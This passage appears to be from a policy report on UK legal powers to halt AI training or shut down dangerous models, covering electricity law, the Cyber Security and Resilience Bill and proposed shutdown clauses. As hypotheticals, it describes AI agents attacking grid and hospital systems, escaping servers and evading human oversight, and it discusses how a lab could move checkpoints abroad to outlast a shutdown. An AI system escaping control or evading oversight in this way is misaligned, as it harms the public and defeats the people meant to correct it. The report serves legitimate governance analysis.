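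Apple also challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025 (Singh and Johnson, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, 2025). Two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, then brought their own claim with two individuals. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the tribunal told the government in July to agree "assumed facts" with Apple, so that judges could hear as much as possible in public without anyone confirming that the notice existed.

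The American government had objected from the start. President Trump compared the demand to something China would do, and Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in September the Home Office issued a second notice, which covered only British users, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*. On 6 October the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. Computer Weekly reported that both sides had agreed to the dismissal.

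Apple filed a new claim in July 2026 and confirmed it publicly in August, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Apple launches legal appeal over UK demand for user data* (2026). The Home Office still would not say whether any notice existed. Yet two members of Congress told the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the American vice president and attorney general about the dispute but forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

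The tribunal ended that part of the argument on 19 November 2026 by confirming that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). Judges normally have to accept ministers' views about harm to national security unless those views are irrational or otherwise legally flawed. But according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026), the Home Secretary had produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had done any damage. The government said it had investigated the press leaks and found no official source, but gave no details. The judges inferred that the government had authorised the briefings itself (Crane, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, 2026).

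A government spokesperson then said the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies, according to Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026). The notice's detailed terms are still secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and expects to hold the full hearing in the first half of 2027.

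It is not entirely clear whether Apple has obeyed. Computer Weekly wrote that Apple withdrew the feature rather than comply, but Martin's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* (2026) says that withdrawing it appeared to amount to compliance. The answer may differ between the notices, because withdrawing the feature only in Britain could not have satisfied a demand for worldwide access but might satisfy one limited to British users. Even if Apple has complied, it would have a reason to sue, since it says it wants to offer the feature in Britain again.

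### If ministers gave a lab a similar order

If the order concerned a product, a lab could respond as Apple did, for example by withdrawing an encrypted chatbot from Britain while still selling it elsewhere. But a lab ordered to stop a training run in Ohio could not comply only in Britain, so it would have to obey the order, fight it in court or defy it.

The American government would probably get involved. It supported removing Huawei from British networks, and that order has survived. It opposed the first Apple notice, and Britain narrowed its demand within about eight months. These are only two cases, and the main American complaint about the Apple notice was that Britain wanted access to Americans' private data. That complaint would not apply to an order about AI safety. But if Britain tried to stop an American company from training a model in the United States, the American government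 might object even more strongly, unless it shared the concern about the model.

Ministers did get a lasting result inside Britain. Despite Apple's challenges, British users have been without Advanced Data Protection for well over a year. A lab that contested an order about a British service might also have to keep the service switched off until the case ended.

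## Could ministers switch off an AI data centre's electricity?

A training run might survive if a data centre lost its outside data cables, but not if it lost power. Section 96 of the Electricity Act 1989 lets ministers give directions to electricity companies, and a network company could disconnect a data centre within minutes of receiving one. But ministers can give these directions for only two purposes, both related to protecting the electricity system, so an order to cut off a lab because of its AI work would probably be unlawful.

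### Who supplies a large data centre?

Several companies stand between a power station and a rack of chips, and most of them need a licence.

| Who | What they do | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Produces electricity | Generation licence, or an exemption |
| Transmission owner | Owns the high-voltage lines that cross the country | Transmission licence |
| Distributor | Runs the regional network that most customers connect to | Distribution licence |
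| Supplier | Sells the electricity and bills the customer | Supply licence, or an exemption |
| National Energy System Operator (NESO) | Balances supply and demand across Great Britain, and handles connections to the transmission network | Electricity system operator licence |
| Data centre | Uses the electricity | None, unless it also generates or supplies |

The distributor controls the electricity connection for most data centres. The largest sites may connect directly to the transmission network, where they deal with the National Energy System Operator (NESO). Turning off a power station would not cut off a particular customer, because the grid pools electricity from all power stations.

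### What section 96 allows

Section 96 applies to licence holders and to anyone who generates or supplies electricity under an exemption. It does not cover a lab just because the lab uses electricity. But large data centres usually have their own generators, and if the operator runs them under an exemption, ministers could perhaps direct the operator itself.

Ministers can give directions "of a general character", such as telling every distributor to improve security at its substations. They can also order a company to do, or not do, a particular thing, which could include opening the switch that feeds one customer. Either kind of direction must appear to the minister to be "requisite or expedient" for at least one of these purposes:

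- preserving the security of buildings or installations used for generating, transmitting or supplying electricity, or for smart meter communications
- mitigating the effects of any civil emergency that may occur

The minister must first consult the company that will receive the direction, but need not consult the customer who will lose power. The section sets no minimum period for consultation, so a few hours might be enough in an urgent case. The company must obey the direction, even if this conflicts with its other duties under the Act.

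Ministers must lay a copy of the direction before Parliament unless they think disclosure would harm national security or someone's commercial interests. They can forbid the company to disclose the direction on the same grounds, so a lab might not learn of it until the power went off.

Ministers can act before an emergency happens, since the section covers one that "may occur". But it defines a civil emergency as a natural disaster or other emergency that, in the minister's opinion, is or may be likely to disrupt electricity supplies. An AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not meet that definition.

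### Why cutting off a lab would probably be unlawful

Under *Padfield*, a minister may use section 96 only for the purposes Parliament gave it. Stopping dangerous AI research is not one of them, and disconnecting a lab would not normally make any power station or substation safer.

The section leaves a lot to the minister's opinion, but courts can check whether that opinion had a reasonable factual basis. The House of Lords held this in *Tameside* (1976), a case about a council's school reorganisation. A minister therefore could not just assert that a training run threatened the grid.

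The government has also treated section 96 as a power for electricity shortages. Its *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026) describes using it to order planned power cuts. When ministers wanted a wider national security power over the system operator in 2023, the government's *Future System Operator Second Policy Consultation and Update* explained that existing energy legislation focused on emergencies with an imminent, severe risk to life. Ministers would have had less need for a new power if section 96 already let them act on any security threat. The government's past view would not bind a court, but a lab's lawyers would cite it as evidence of what the section means.

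Ministers would have a much better case if AI agents running at the site were trying to break into power station control systems, because disconnecting the site could then help preserve the security of electricity installations. The lab might reply that Parliament was thinking of fences and guards in 1989, but courts often apply old statutory words to new technology, and "security" can easily include protection against hacking.

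The civil emergency purpose is slightly harder to use because it refers to mitigating an emergency's effects, not preventing one. But ministers could argue that cutting off the agents would limit the damage from an attack that had begun or was about to begin.

To apply this argument to a model still in training, ministers would also have to believe that the finished model could attack the grid, that someone would use it that way or fail to contain it, and that stopping the training run was a sensible way to protect the grid. AISI's finding that models are improving quickly at cyber tasks supports only the first of these beliefs. A court might accept the argument if the lab's agents had already attacked an electricity company, but probably not if ministers had only a general forecast.

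### Directions to the system operator

NESO's licence gives ministers a power with a wider purpose. Condition B4 of the *Electricity System Operator Licence* (2024), from the energy regulator Ofgem, lets them direct NESO when they think that a national security risk may harm the energy system or the "continuity of essential services", and that a direction is in the interest of national security. They can require NESO to take an action, refrain from one or hand over information.

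Condition B4 lists essential services separately from the energy system, so they presumably include hospitals and water. Ministers who feared that AI agents would disrupt hospitals could rely on this condition more easily than on section 96. They might even use it against a model that could help cause a pandemic, because a pandemic would disrupt health services.

But a direction can only make NESO do what it is already able to do. According to Ofgem's *Statutory Consultation on National Energy System Operator (NESO) Licences* (2024), the government said that NESO would have to comply only where the action was within its "power and control", and that the power to direct NESO would not let it give new kinds of orders to other companies. If a data centre connects to a distributor's network, NESO would need existing authority to make the distributor disconnect it. NESO can order distributors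 to reduce demand when the grid is short of electricity, but that doesn't give it a general power to choose which customers to disconnect.

A site on the transmission network is more exposed, because NESO deals with it directly. The direction would release NESO from any conflicting licence obligation, but not necessarily from its contract with the customer, who could ask a court to enforce it. Ofgem said that the industry codes, which form part of these contracts, would reflect the new power, so the outcome could depend on the codes' exact wording.

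The government also owns NESO. Under the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *National Energy System Operator (NESO)* (2026), an agreement on how the company is run, ministers can instruct it as shareholder but have promised to raise concerns informally first. A shareholder's instruction doesn't release NESO from its licence, so condition B4 is the stronger power. The agreement says ministers would generally use B4 in exceptional circumstances, when other routes are not enough.

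Distributors would be more useful to ministers, since they control more of the switches. The Electricity Act allows licences to require holders to obey ministers' directions on specified matters, so Ofgem could try to add a version of condition B4 to distributors' licences without a new Act. That would take months of consultation, and the companies could appeal to the competition regulator. Ofgem would also find it awkward to justify a condition aimed at AI, because its main statutory objective is to protect energy consumers.

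### Refusing or delaying a grid connection

Condition B4 may work better against data centres that do not exist yet, because NESO much more clearly controls whether to offer a new transmission connection than whether a distributor cuts off an existing customer.

NESO must normally offer terms to applicants, and its licence forbids it to discriminate unduly between them when it carries out connection works. Distributors have a similar legal duty to connect customers on request, with some exceptions. Neither could ordinarily refuse a data centre because it disapproved of the tenant's AI research.

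A direction under condition B4 would override NESO's licence duties. In its 2023 consultation, the UK Government gave the example of telling the operator not to sign contracts for goods or services that posed a national security risk. An order not to offer a data centre a connection agreement would work in much the same way, although that is a different kind of contract. Ministers would still need a reason to think that this particular data centre created a risk to the energy system or essential services. They could find such a reason more easily if a hostile state controlled the developer than if Google wanted to train a larger model.

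Favouring other projects would carry less legal risk than blocking one. NESO's licence lets it designate projects for better treatment under its published connection methods. A lab without that designation might wait longer for power even if no one had ordered a refusal. NESO would still have to apply the methods fairly.

Delaying a grid connection has no effect on a data centre that already has one. The developer of a new data centre could avoid the delay by installing gas generators or building in another country.

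### Disconnection for safety or debt

Electricity companies can also cut off a customer's power without an order from ministers. Under the Energy Networks Association's *National Terms of Connection*, a large customer's right to be connected to the distributor's network does not include a right to have the power on. The distributor can cut the power immediately if it reasonably believes that the customer's installation, or the way it operates, poses an immediate threat of injury or material damage to any person or property.

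That wording is broad. The installation includes "devices" used at the premises, and AI chips are devices. If agents on those chips were disabling a hospital's systems, a distributor could argue that the way the installation was operating threatened to injure people. Even if the threat was not immediate, the distributor could disconnect the site after giving as much notice as was reasonably practicable.

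A court would probably read the clause more narrowly, because the contract is about electrical connections and the surrounding terms deal with electrical hazards. The distributor would also have to form its own opinion of the danger. Ministers could send it evidence, but the clause gives them no power to make it act. A distributor that misjudged the danger could face a large claim from the customer.

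Sharp swings in a data centre's electricity demand could be a better reason to disconnect it. Demand can swing sharply when thousands of chips start and stop work together during training, and swings large enough to damage equipment would justify disconnection. The lab could then fix the problem, for instance by using batteries to smooth its demand, and resume training.

Individual agreements can contain further terms. A draft agreement for high-voltage customers lists circumstances in which National Grid can order a customer to disconnect at once, or reduce its permitted capacity to zero.

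NESO's *CUSC* (2024), the code governing connections to the transmission network, allows disconnection on 48 hours' notice if a customer's bill is still unpaid seven working days after it was due. For a serious breach that the customer can correct, NESO must normally allow 28 days to correct it before giving that notice. The customer can also start a formal dispute, which can delay disconnection.

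If the customer's supplier loses its licence, the customer has five days from NESO's notice to say that it has found another supplier. These rules are useful against a bankrupt data centre company, but a rich lab can pay its bills and change supplier.

### Emergency measures

The Energy Act 1976 contains the power best suited to an order to stop AI training. It lets ministers direct any business that uses electricity, including by prohibiting the use of electricity for specified purposes or at specified times. In principle, they could forbid a data centre to use electricity for training AI models while letting it keep hospital records online.

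But this is an emergency power. The King in Council must first declare that the Act's full powers are available, either to meet international obligations over fuel shortages or because of an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies. A declaration on the second ground lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. A dangerous AI model would not justify a declaration unless it threatened those supplies.

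The Act does give ministers one power they can use at any time. After consulting organisations that represent those affected, they can make an order restricting the use of electricity if they think this is desirable for conserving energy. An order limiting how much electricity anyone could use for large training runs would fit those words, and frontier training uses a great deal of energy.

The difficulty is again the order's purpose. If ministers really wanted to slow down AI and mentioned energy only to bring the order within the Act, a court would probably strike it down. A court would be more likely to uphold an order that was part of a real conservation programme covering other heavy users too. Such an order might happen to slow a lab down, but ministers could not tailor it to the danger of particular models.

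Planned rota disconnection is also an emergency measure. Under the government's emergency code, distributors divide customers into 18 blocks, each with about 5% of demand, and cut them off in turn for about three hours at a time. The rota is meant to share a shortage as fairly as possible, so ministers could not properly use it to single out a lab.

Some data centres can apply for protection from the rota if essential services depend on them. They must normally show that they cannot install standby generators, or that generators alone would not keep those services going. A data centre used only to train AI models would be unlikely to qualify.

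### What would happen at a 100-megawatt site?

A hypothetical data centre in southern England uses 100 megawatts, which would make it one of Britain's largest. A lab rents 80 megawatts of it for a training run, and a bank and several smaller companies use the rest. The site connects to the local distributor's network. Its batteries can carry the full load for five minutes, and its diesel generators can carry it for 48 hours without refuelling. These figures are assumptions, and real sites vary.

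Agents at the site have been attacking power stations, and the energy secretary decides that section 96 applies. After consulting the distributor, the energy secretary directs it to disconnect the site and keep the direction secret. Engineers in the distributor's control room open the switches on both the site's supply cables. The distributor's standard terms let it do this without notice when acting on a legally binding direction.

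Disconnecting a data centre does not affect its neighbours' power if it has its own circuit, which the emergency code calls a discrete feeder. If the circuit is shared, the distributor might have to send someone to open a switch at the site or cut off other customers too. Either way, it cannot disconnect an AI lab's chips and leave on a bank's computers in the same data centre, because it controls the supply to the whole site but not the wiring inside.

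People in the building may not notice much at first, because the batteries take over at once and the generators start within a minute or so. At full load the generators burn about 25,000 litres of diesel an hour, so the 48-hour reserve is about 1.2 million litres. To go on longer, the site would need about 17 tanker loads a day. Environmental permits often limit how many hours backup diesels can run, but a site with gas engines and its own gas pipeline could continue for much longer.

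The direction to the distributor does not forbid any of this, so ministers would need another order to stop the generators. They could try section 96 again if the operator was generating under a licence or an exemption, but they would have to show that the new direction also served one of the two permitted purposes. The Act's separate powers over the operators of certain power stations, covered in the UK Government's *Fuel Security Code* (2019), are mainly for securing fuel supplies. The Cyber Bill might let ministers give orders directly to the data centre operator.

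Two days is also long enough for the lab to ask the High Court to suspend the direction.

Even if the power fails completely, the lab loses little work. Labs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the other information needed to resume a run. If this lab saves one every 30 minutes, a sudden power cut destroys at most half an hour of training. If the batteries and generators work, the lab can save a final checkpoint and lose almost nothing.

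A full checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model might take up 14 terabytes, about seven times as much as the weights alone. The lab could send that abroad over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over three hours, well before the diesel ran out. If it had enough spare chips in America, it could resume the run there the same day. A lab with no other large data centre would have to wait until the power came back or it could rent chips elsewhere, so the order would disrupt a small British company much more than Google.

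## What would the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill add?

The Cyber Bill would let ministers give orders to the companies that run data centres. Unlike an electricity distributor, a data centre operator can switch off one customer's chips while leaving everyone else's on, or stop the backup generators. But the Bill's main power depends on a computer system being compromised or under threat, and a training run that goes to plan would not by itself meet that condition.

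On 6 December 2026 the Bill was still not law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both Houses must agree on the text before the Bill can receive Royal Assent. They disagree on at least Lords Amendment 108, which MPs rejected by 260 votes to 98, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Lords can give way, insist on their version or propose a compromise. Much of the Bill will also need further regulations before it takes effect.

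### Which data centres the Bill would cover

The Bill would amend the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, Britain's main cyber security rules for essential services. Those rules cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some online services. The Bill would add data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, meaning the building can supply at least that much power to its computers, not counting cooling. The threshold is 10 megawatts for an enterprise data centre, which a company runs only for its own needs.

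One megawatt is enough for roughly 700 H100 chips, so the rules would cover any British site where a lab could train a frontier model. But they would not cover a lab's own 9-megawatt data centre. Such a site could hold about 6,000 H100s, which would give it slightly more computing power than Isambard-AI. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed letting Ofcom apply the rules to smaller data centres if an incident at one would seriously affect the economy or daily life.

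Operators would have to manage the risks to their systems and report serious incidents. According to Business Quarter, they would have to send a short notification within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. They would have to report some incidents that threatened their systems even if the service was not interrupted, and would also have to tell affected customers. The maximum fine for serious failures would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

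These duties protect a data centre against hackers and breakdowns, but they do not require the operator to ask what its customers are computing. An operator could comply fully while a customer used its chips to train a dangerous model.

### The power to give directions

Clause 43 matters more for AI labs. It lets a minister give a direction to a "regulated person", an organisation covered by the cyber security rules. The minister can do this only if they consider that a security compromise of a relevant computer system, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security. The direction must be necessary, and its requirements must be proportionate.

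The Bill's broad definition of a security compromise includes anything that damages a system's security, availability, functionality or reliability, any unauthorised access to the system or exploitation of it, and the loss of data stored on it.

A direction can require the recipient to do, or not do, a particular thing. For example, a minister could tell an operator to change how it manages its systems, disable some equipment, hand over information or bring in an outside expert. The minister must consult the recipient first where practicable, unless that would harm national security, so a data centre operator could receive an urgent direction within hours.

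The minister can also order the recipient to keep the direction secret and withhold it from Parliament on national security grounds. In February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked the cyber security minister how Parliament could scrutinise secret directions. Spencer raised the subject again two weeks later on a point of order, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

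Ministers can tell a regulator to monitor whether the recipient of a direction is complying, and the Bill provides for inspections. The maximum fine for disobeying is £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A data centre operator that disobeyed a direction would pay the fine itself, even if it had disobeyed to keep a lab's business.

### Could a direction stop a customer's training run?

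Much depends on the facts, as the earlier electricity example shows, where a lab rents 80 megawatts of a data centre's capacity and a bank uses some of the rest.

If the lab's AI agents broke into the operator's own power and cooling controls, that would plainly be a security compromise. A minister who thought it endangered national security could order the operator to disconnect the lab's servers. If that was not enough, the minister could probably order the operator to shut down the whole building.

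Directing the data centre operator would be harder if the agents stayed on the lab's rented servers and attacked hospitals over the internet, because the data centre's systems would be working normally. Ministers could direct the hospitals to disconnect, since their systems would be compromised and the rules cover the health service. To direct the operator, ministers could argue that the agents were exploiting its systems without authorisation, because data centre contracts normally forbid hacking. This is a reasonable argument, and a judge would be reluctant to reject it during the attack. The operator might reply that it had rented out the space and power, and that the lab's servers were not its systems.

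The clause probably would not cover a training run merely because ministers feared it. They would have to say that the finished model threatened to compromise the data centre, and that this created a national security risk now. This claim might be credible if an earlier model from the same lab had broken out of its servers at that data centre. A general forecast that more capable models might escape would be much weaker evidence, even after the agent incidents of summer 2026.

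Where clause 43 applies, it would work better than an electricity direction. The data centre's operator usually controls both the power and the room where outside cables enter the building. A minister could tell the operator to cut the lab's data links first and its electricity afterwards, so that the lab could not send its weights abroad while running on backup generators. Other customers in the building, such as a bank, could carry on as normal.

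### Could ministers direct the lab itself?

DeepMind Technologies does not run an essential service, and the cyber security rules do not cover a company just because it develops AI. But the 2018 Regulations already apply to online search engines and cloud computing services, so Google could receive a direction about the systems behind its search and cloud businesses.

A lab that sells access to its models over the internet might also count as a cloud provider. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of regulated digital services. They said this was to probe whether the Bill already covered generative AI. Their amendment appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which shows the changes peers and ministers had proposed by 26 August.

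Government amendments on the same list could matter far more to the labs. They would let ministers extend clause 43 by regulation to anyone who provides "essential goods or services", meaning those without which an essential activity would be at risk of disruption. Ministers would decide which activities were essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society.

An AI lab could meet that definition if hospitals or electricity companies came to depend on its models. The amendments cover a company that carries on an essential activity only if it does so in the UK, but they set no such condition for a supplier of essential goods or services. Ministers could therefore name an American lab that supplied British hospitals from servers in Ohio.

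Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations before ministers could make them. In an urgent case, ministers could make them immediately, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved them. If the amendments survive into the final Act, ministers could name a lab and send it a direction in the same week.

The direction would still have to concern a compromise of the lab's own systems, either those it used to supply the essential service or those associated with them. If hackers stole the weights of the model that the hospitals used, ministers could order the lab to secure its servers. If escaped agents were moving between the lab's training cluster and the servers that answered the hospitals' requests, ministers could try to order a pause in training. They could not use the power against a well-contained training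 run just because the lab had British hospitals as customers.

Enforcing a direction against servers in America would be as difficult as it is under existing law.

### Barring a lab from essential services

In August the government also proposed "vendor-related directions". Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, described the plan as a potential ban on buying from risky suppliers. It would extend ministers' approach to Huawei in telecoms to other essential sectors.

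A minister could give an essential organisation a vendor-related direction if its use of another company's goods, services or facilities posed, or could pose, a risk to national security, even if there had been no compromise. The organisation might have to stop using the product, remove it or change how it used it. The direction could cover things done outside Britain, whether the supplier was British or foreign.

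If an American lab's agents had repeatedly escaped from tests, and British electricity companies used the same model to help run their networks, ministers could tell those companies to stop using it. Ministers could also act before any incident, for example because a foreign government could order the lab to change or withdraw the model. They would have to consult the electricity companies and the lab, unless doing so was impractical or would harm national security.

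The amendments would also let ministers require essential organisations to refer certain contracts to them, including proposed ones, so that ministers could decide whether to step in. Regulations could define these contracts by value, importance to an essential service, or supplier. A hospital trust might then need to refer a large contract for AI agents before signing it.

This would give ministers more influence over labs than the telecoms power does, because a lab has more to lose from being shut out of health, energy and transport than from being shut out by phone companies alone. But it would still only let ministers cut off a lab's customers, not stop the lab from training models.

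Ministers would have to publish a notice of each vendor-related direction with a summary and reasons, leaving out anything that would harm national security or do unreasonable commercial damage. They would also report to Parliament every year on how many of these directions they had given and in which sectors.

### The AI agent clause

The government added its clause on AI agents late, but moved quickly. On 12 October 2026 it announced that it would consider using the Bill to protect essential services against loss of control, where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said officials would also look at how to identify and report near misses, and would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators affected. Ministers tabled the clause a week later, and the Lords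 agreed to it on 26 October.

The aim is to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would make secondary legislation after consulting industry. Until they do, a lab will not know exactly what it must report or whom it must let in.

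Smith (2026) gave a much more alarming account in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The article said that officials could inspect and run tests at AI companies largely as they saw fit, order developers to run their own tests, and penalise those that refused. It argued that the clause would apply to developers anywhere in the world. Smith wrote that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the Bill could cover both the model and its developer as a "critical supplier".

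The government describes the regime as narrow. During the Bill's second reading, a minister called the scope of the existing regulations "precise" and described them as a targeted security intervention, according to Westminster Brief. The October announcement also focused on protecting services such as hospitals and utilities, not regulating AI development in general.

Smith is right that an American lab can qualify as a critical supplier. A regulator decides by looking at whom a company supplies and what would happen if the supply failed, not at where the company is based.

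A lab would become a critical supplier only if a regulator designated it. Under the Bill, the lab must supply a regulated organisation directly and rely on computer systems to do so. An incident affecting those systems must also be capable of disrupting essential services, and the disruption must be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life. A lab might qualify if an electricity company let the lab's AI agent control its network, but not if the company only used the lab's chatbot to draft emails.

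Smith's least convincing example is open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer that publishes its weights may have no contract with the energy company and may not know the company is using the model. It would be hard to call this direct supply. If another business turned the model into a product for energy companies, that business would be a more natural critical supplier than the developer.

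Peers also worried that the critical supplier rules were too broad. Lord Ravensdale proposed barring regulators from designating a company only because it supplied a single essential operator, and requiring them to assess first whether its failure would pose a systemic risk. That would protect a small AI company with one important customer, but probably not a frontier lab whose models many essential services used.

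Who is right about the agent clause will depend largely on the regulations. Ministers could limit the regulations to operators that use AI agents and ask them to report what went wrong. Or they could require developers to open up their systems and test models before supplying them to critical sectors. Smith's complaint about scrutiny has some force, since the Lords agreed to the clause only two weeks after ministers first said publicly that they were considering such measures. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November.

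Smith also warned that more regulation could delay British access to new models, which British companies need in order to find and fix security flaws. The article cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. This suggests that regulation may slow some releases, but the figures do not separate the effect of cyber security rules from the effects of data protection rules, online safety rules or commercial decisions.

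A right to inspect labs and test their models would go beyond anything AISI has now. Inspections and tests might reveal a danger early enough for ministers to use another power. Inspecting and fining a lab would not in itself stop a training run, though a lab might pause one to avoid a penalty.

### The proposed power to shut down data centres

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the superintelligence bill, proposed a new clause to give ministers an explicit shutdown power. The clause, published in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would have applied when an AI system caused or contributed to a serious compromise of important computer systems.

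The Commons finished its first consideration of the Bill on 16 June without adding the clause. The government had a comfortable majority in that day's votes. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs rejected a proposal for a digital sovereignty strategy by 255 votes to 77.

Lord Clement-Jones, Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding, a Conservative, then proposed a similar clause in the Lords. It would have allowed regulations to give ministers power to shut down a data centre, or an AI system deployed on a substantial scale, in an "AI security or operational emergency". UK Parliament's amendment list sets out the test. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe all of the following:

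1. One or more relevant computer systems had suffered a security or operational compromise.
2. An AI system had caused or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting autonomously.
3. The compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or defence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

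Unusually, the clause would have required operators and AI companies to prepare for a shutdown by installing the necessary equipment, keeping a secure communication channel open for ministers and holding regular exercises. After a shutdown, they could not have restarted until they had reported what happened and taken steps to stop it happening again.

The best argument for the clause is that ministers relying on emergency regulations would be making them while AI agents spread between systems. The Civil Contingencies Act might already allow such regulations, but a data centre might have no tested way to shut down one customer, and officials might not know whom to call. The Cabinet Office warned in October that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are used to.

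The clause would also have required ministers to explain each shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. If officials closed premises or turned off systems themselves, the company could have asked the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation.

*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported a different criticism, that Britain also needed to rely less on foreign technology. If hospitals depended on an American AI system, shutting it down in an emergency could cause some of the disruption that the shutdown power was meant to prevent.

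Ministers did not accept the shutdown proposals. They generally held that Parliament should regulate cyber security only where it must, with precise rules for essential services. A power to switch off almost any AI system used by large numbers of people would be far wider than that. Ministers could also object that it would overlap with emergency regulations and clause 43. The overlap is only partial, because neither of those powers requires companies to prepare for a shutdown in advance.

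The Lords clause also did not expressly make it a crime to ignore the shutdown order, although the regulations might have filled that gap. The clause would have made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for a company to break the rules on equipment, exercises and restarting.

The proposal's official explanation mentions data centres used for training, but ministers could have used the proposed power only after a compromise had happened. A lab that had kept its model contained could have continued training, however dangerous ministers expected the model to become.

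MPs rejected Lords Amendment 108 on 24 November, but the division record identifies the amendment only by number, so it is not clear that the vote was on this subject. The Liberal Democrats did not vote, which would have been odd if the vote had been on a proposal led by their technology spokesman in the Lords. In any case, the government has a majority in the Commons, so peers could now secure a shutdown power only by persuading ministers to accept one.

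### Giving AISI a power to suspend models

Lord Clement-Jones also proposed turning AISI into a regulator for some frontier systems. AISI could have set safety standards, inspected models and their developers' practices, and required companies to fix problems. If a system failed to meet the standards, AISI could have suspended or restricted its deployment.

AISI could have acted when a model's capabilities posed a material risk to the computer systems behind essential activities. This proposal would have allowed earlier action than the shutdown clause, because AISI would not have had to wait until a system was compromised. But AISI could have suspended only the provision and deployment of a model, not its training. A lab's own researchers could have kept using a suspended model, unless a court treated internal use as deployment.

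Baroness Kidron, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Harding proposed stricter "red lines". An AI product that counted as a regulated digital service would have needed AISI's approval before anyone offered it in Britain. The provider would have had to show that the product could not, among other things, evade human oversight, copy itself autonomously to a dangerous extent, or help attackers develop biological weapons for use against critical infrastructure.

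Proving that a model can't do something is harder than showing that it can, because testers can try thousands of requests and still miss the one that works. AISI would have had to either accept some uncertainty, despite the wording, or refuse approval to nearly every capable general-purpose model. The government's own clause avoids this problem by focusing on incidents, inspection and testing, but it lets the lab decide whether to release a model.

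### A possible power to restrict access

Ministers are also reportedly exploring powers to restrict access to dangerous AI systems. At present they mostly rely on persuasion. In October the Cabinet Office quoted Narayan telling companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The new powers could let ministers order companies not to release such a system.

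The Bill's value would depend on whose access ministers could restrict. An order to a lab could stop it from offering a model to the British public while letting AISI and selected security companies keep using it. This would be useful for a model that was very good at hacking, because defenders would need it to find flaws before attackers did. An order to British businesses would be easier to enforce if the lab were foreign, but people could still reach the model through foreign accounts.

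Neither kind of order would work well once a lab had published a model's weights, because users could run their own copies. Ministers would need to act before publication, so they would need to know by then what the model could do. The inspection and testing powers in the agent clause could help them find out, if the regulations apply those powers to developers before release.

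## Can the data protection regulator stop AI training?

The data protection regulator can order a lab to stop training a model on personal data, even if nobody has bought a company or compromised a computer system. An urgent order can take effect after 24 hours. But the regulator has never publicly given a frontier lab such an order, and a lab that received one might be able to keep training on other data.

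Most people still know the regulator as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 abolishes the post of Information Commissioner, whose holder had all the powers, and transfers those powers to a new body, the Information Commission, according to the ICO's *The Information Commission* (2025). A board will run the new body. As of July, the handover was due later in 2026, according to *Ex-senior civil servant among seven new Information Commission NEDs* (Markson, 2026). By October, both names were in use.

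### When training counts as processing

Britain's main data protection rules are in the UK GDPR, its version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They cover the processing of personal data, which is information about an identifiable living person. "Processing" means doing almost anything with the data, including collecting, storing and deleting it.

Labs train frontier models partly on vast collections of web pages, which are full of names, opinions and life stories. Downloading those pages counts as processing personal data, and so does training a model on them, even if the lab only wants the model to learn English and has no interest in the people mentioned. In its December 2024 *response to the consultation series on generative AI*, the ICO rejected the argument that "incidental" processing doesn't count.

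A lab needs a lawful basis for using personal data in training. It can't realistically get consent from everyone who appears on the web, so labs rely on "legitimate interests". To use this basis, a lab must have a legitimate purpose and need the personal data to achieve it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that purpose.

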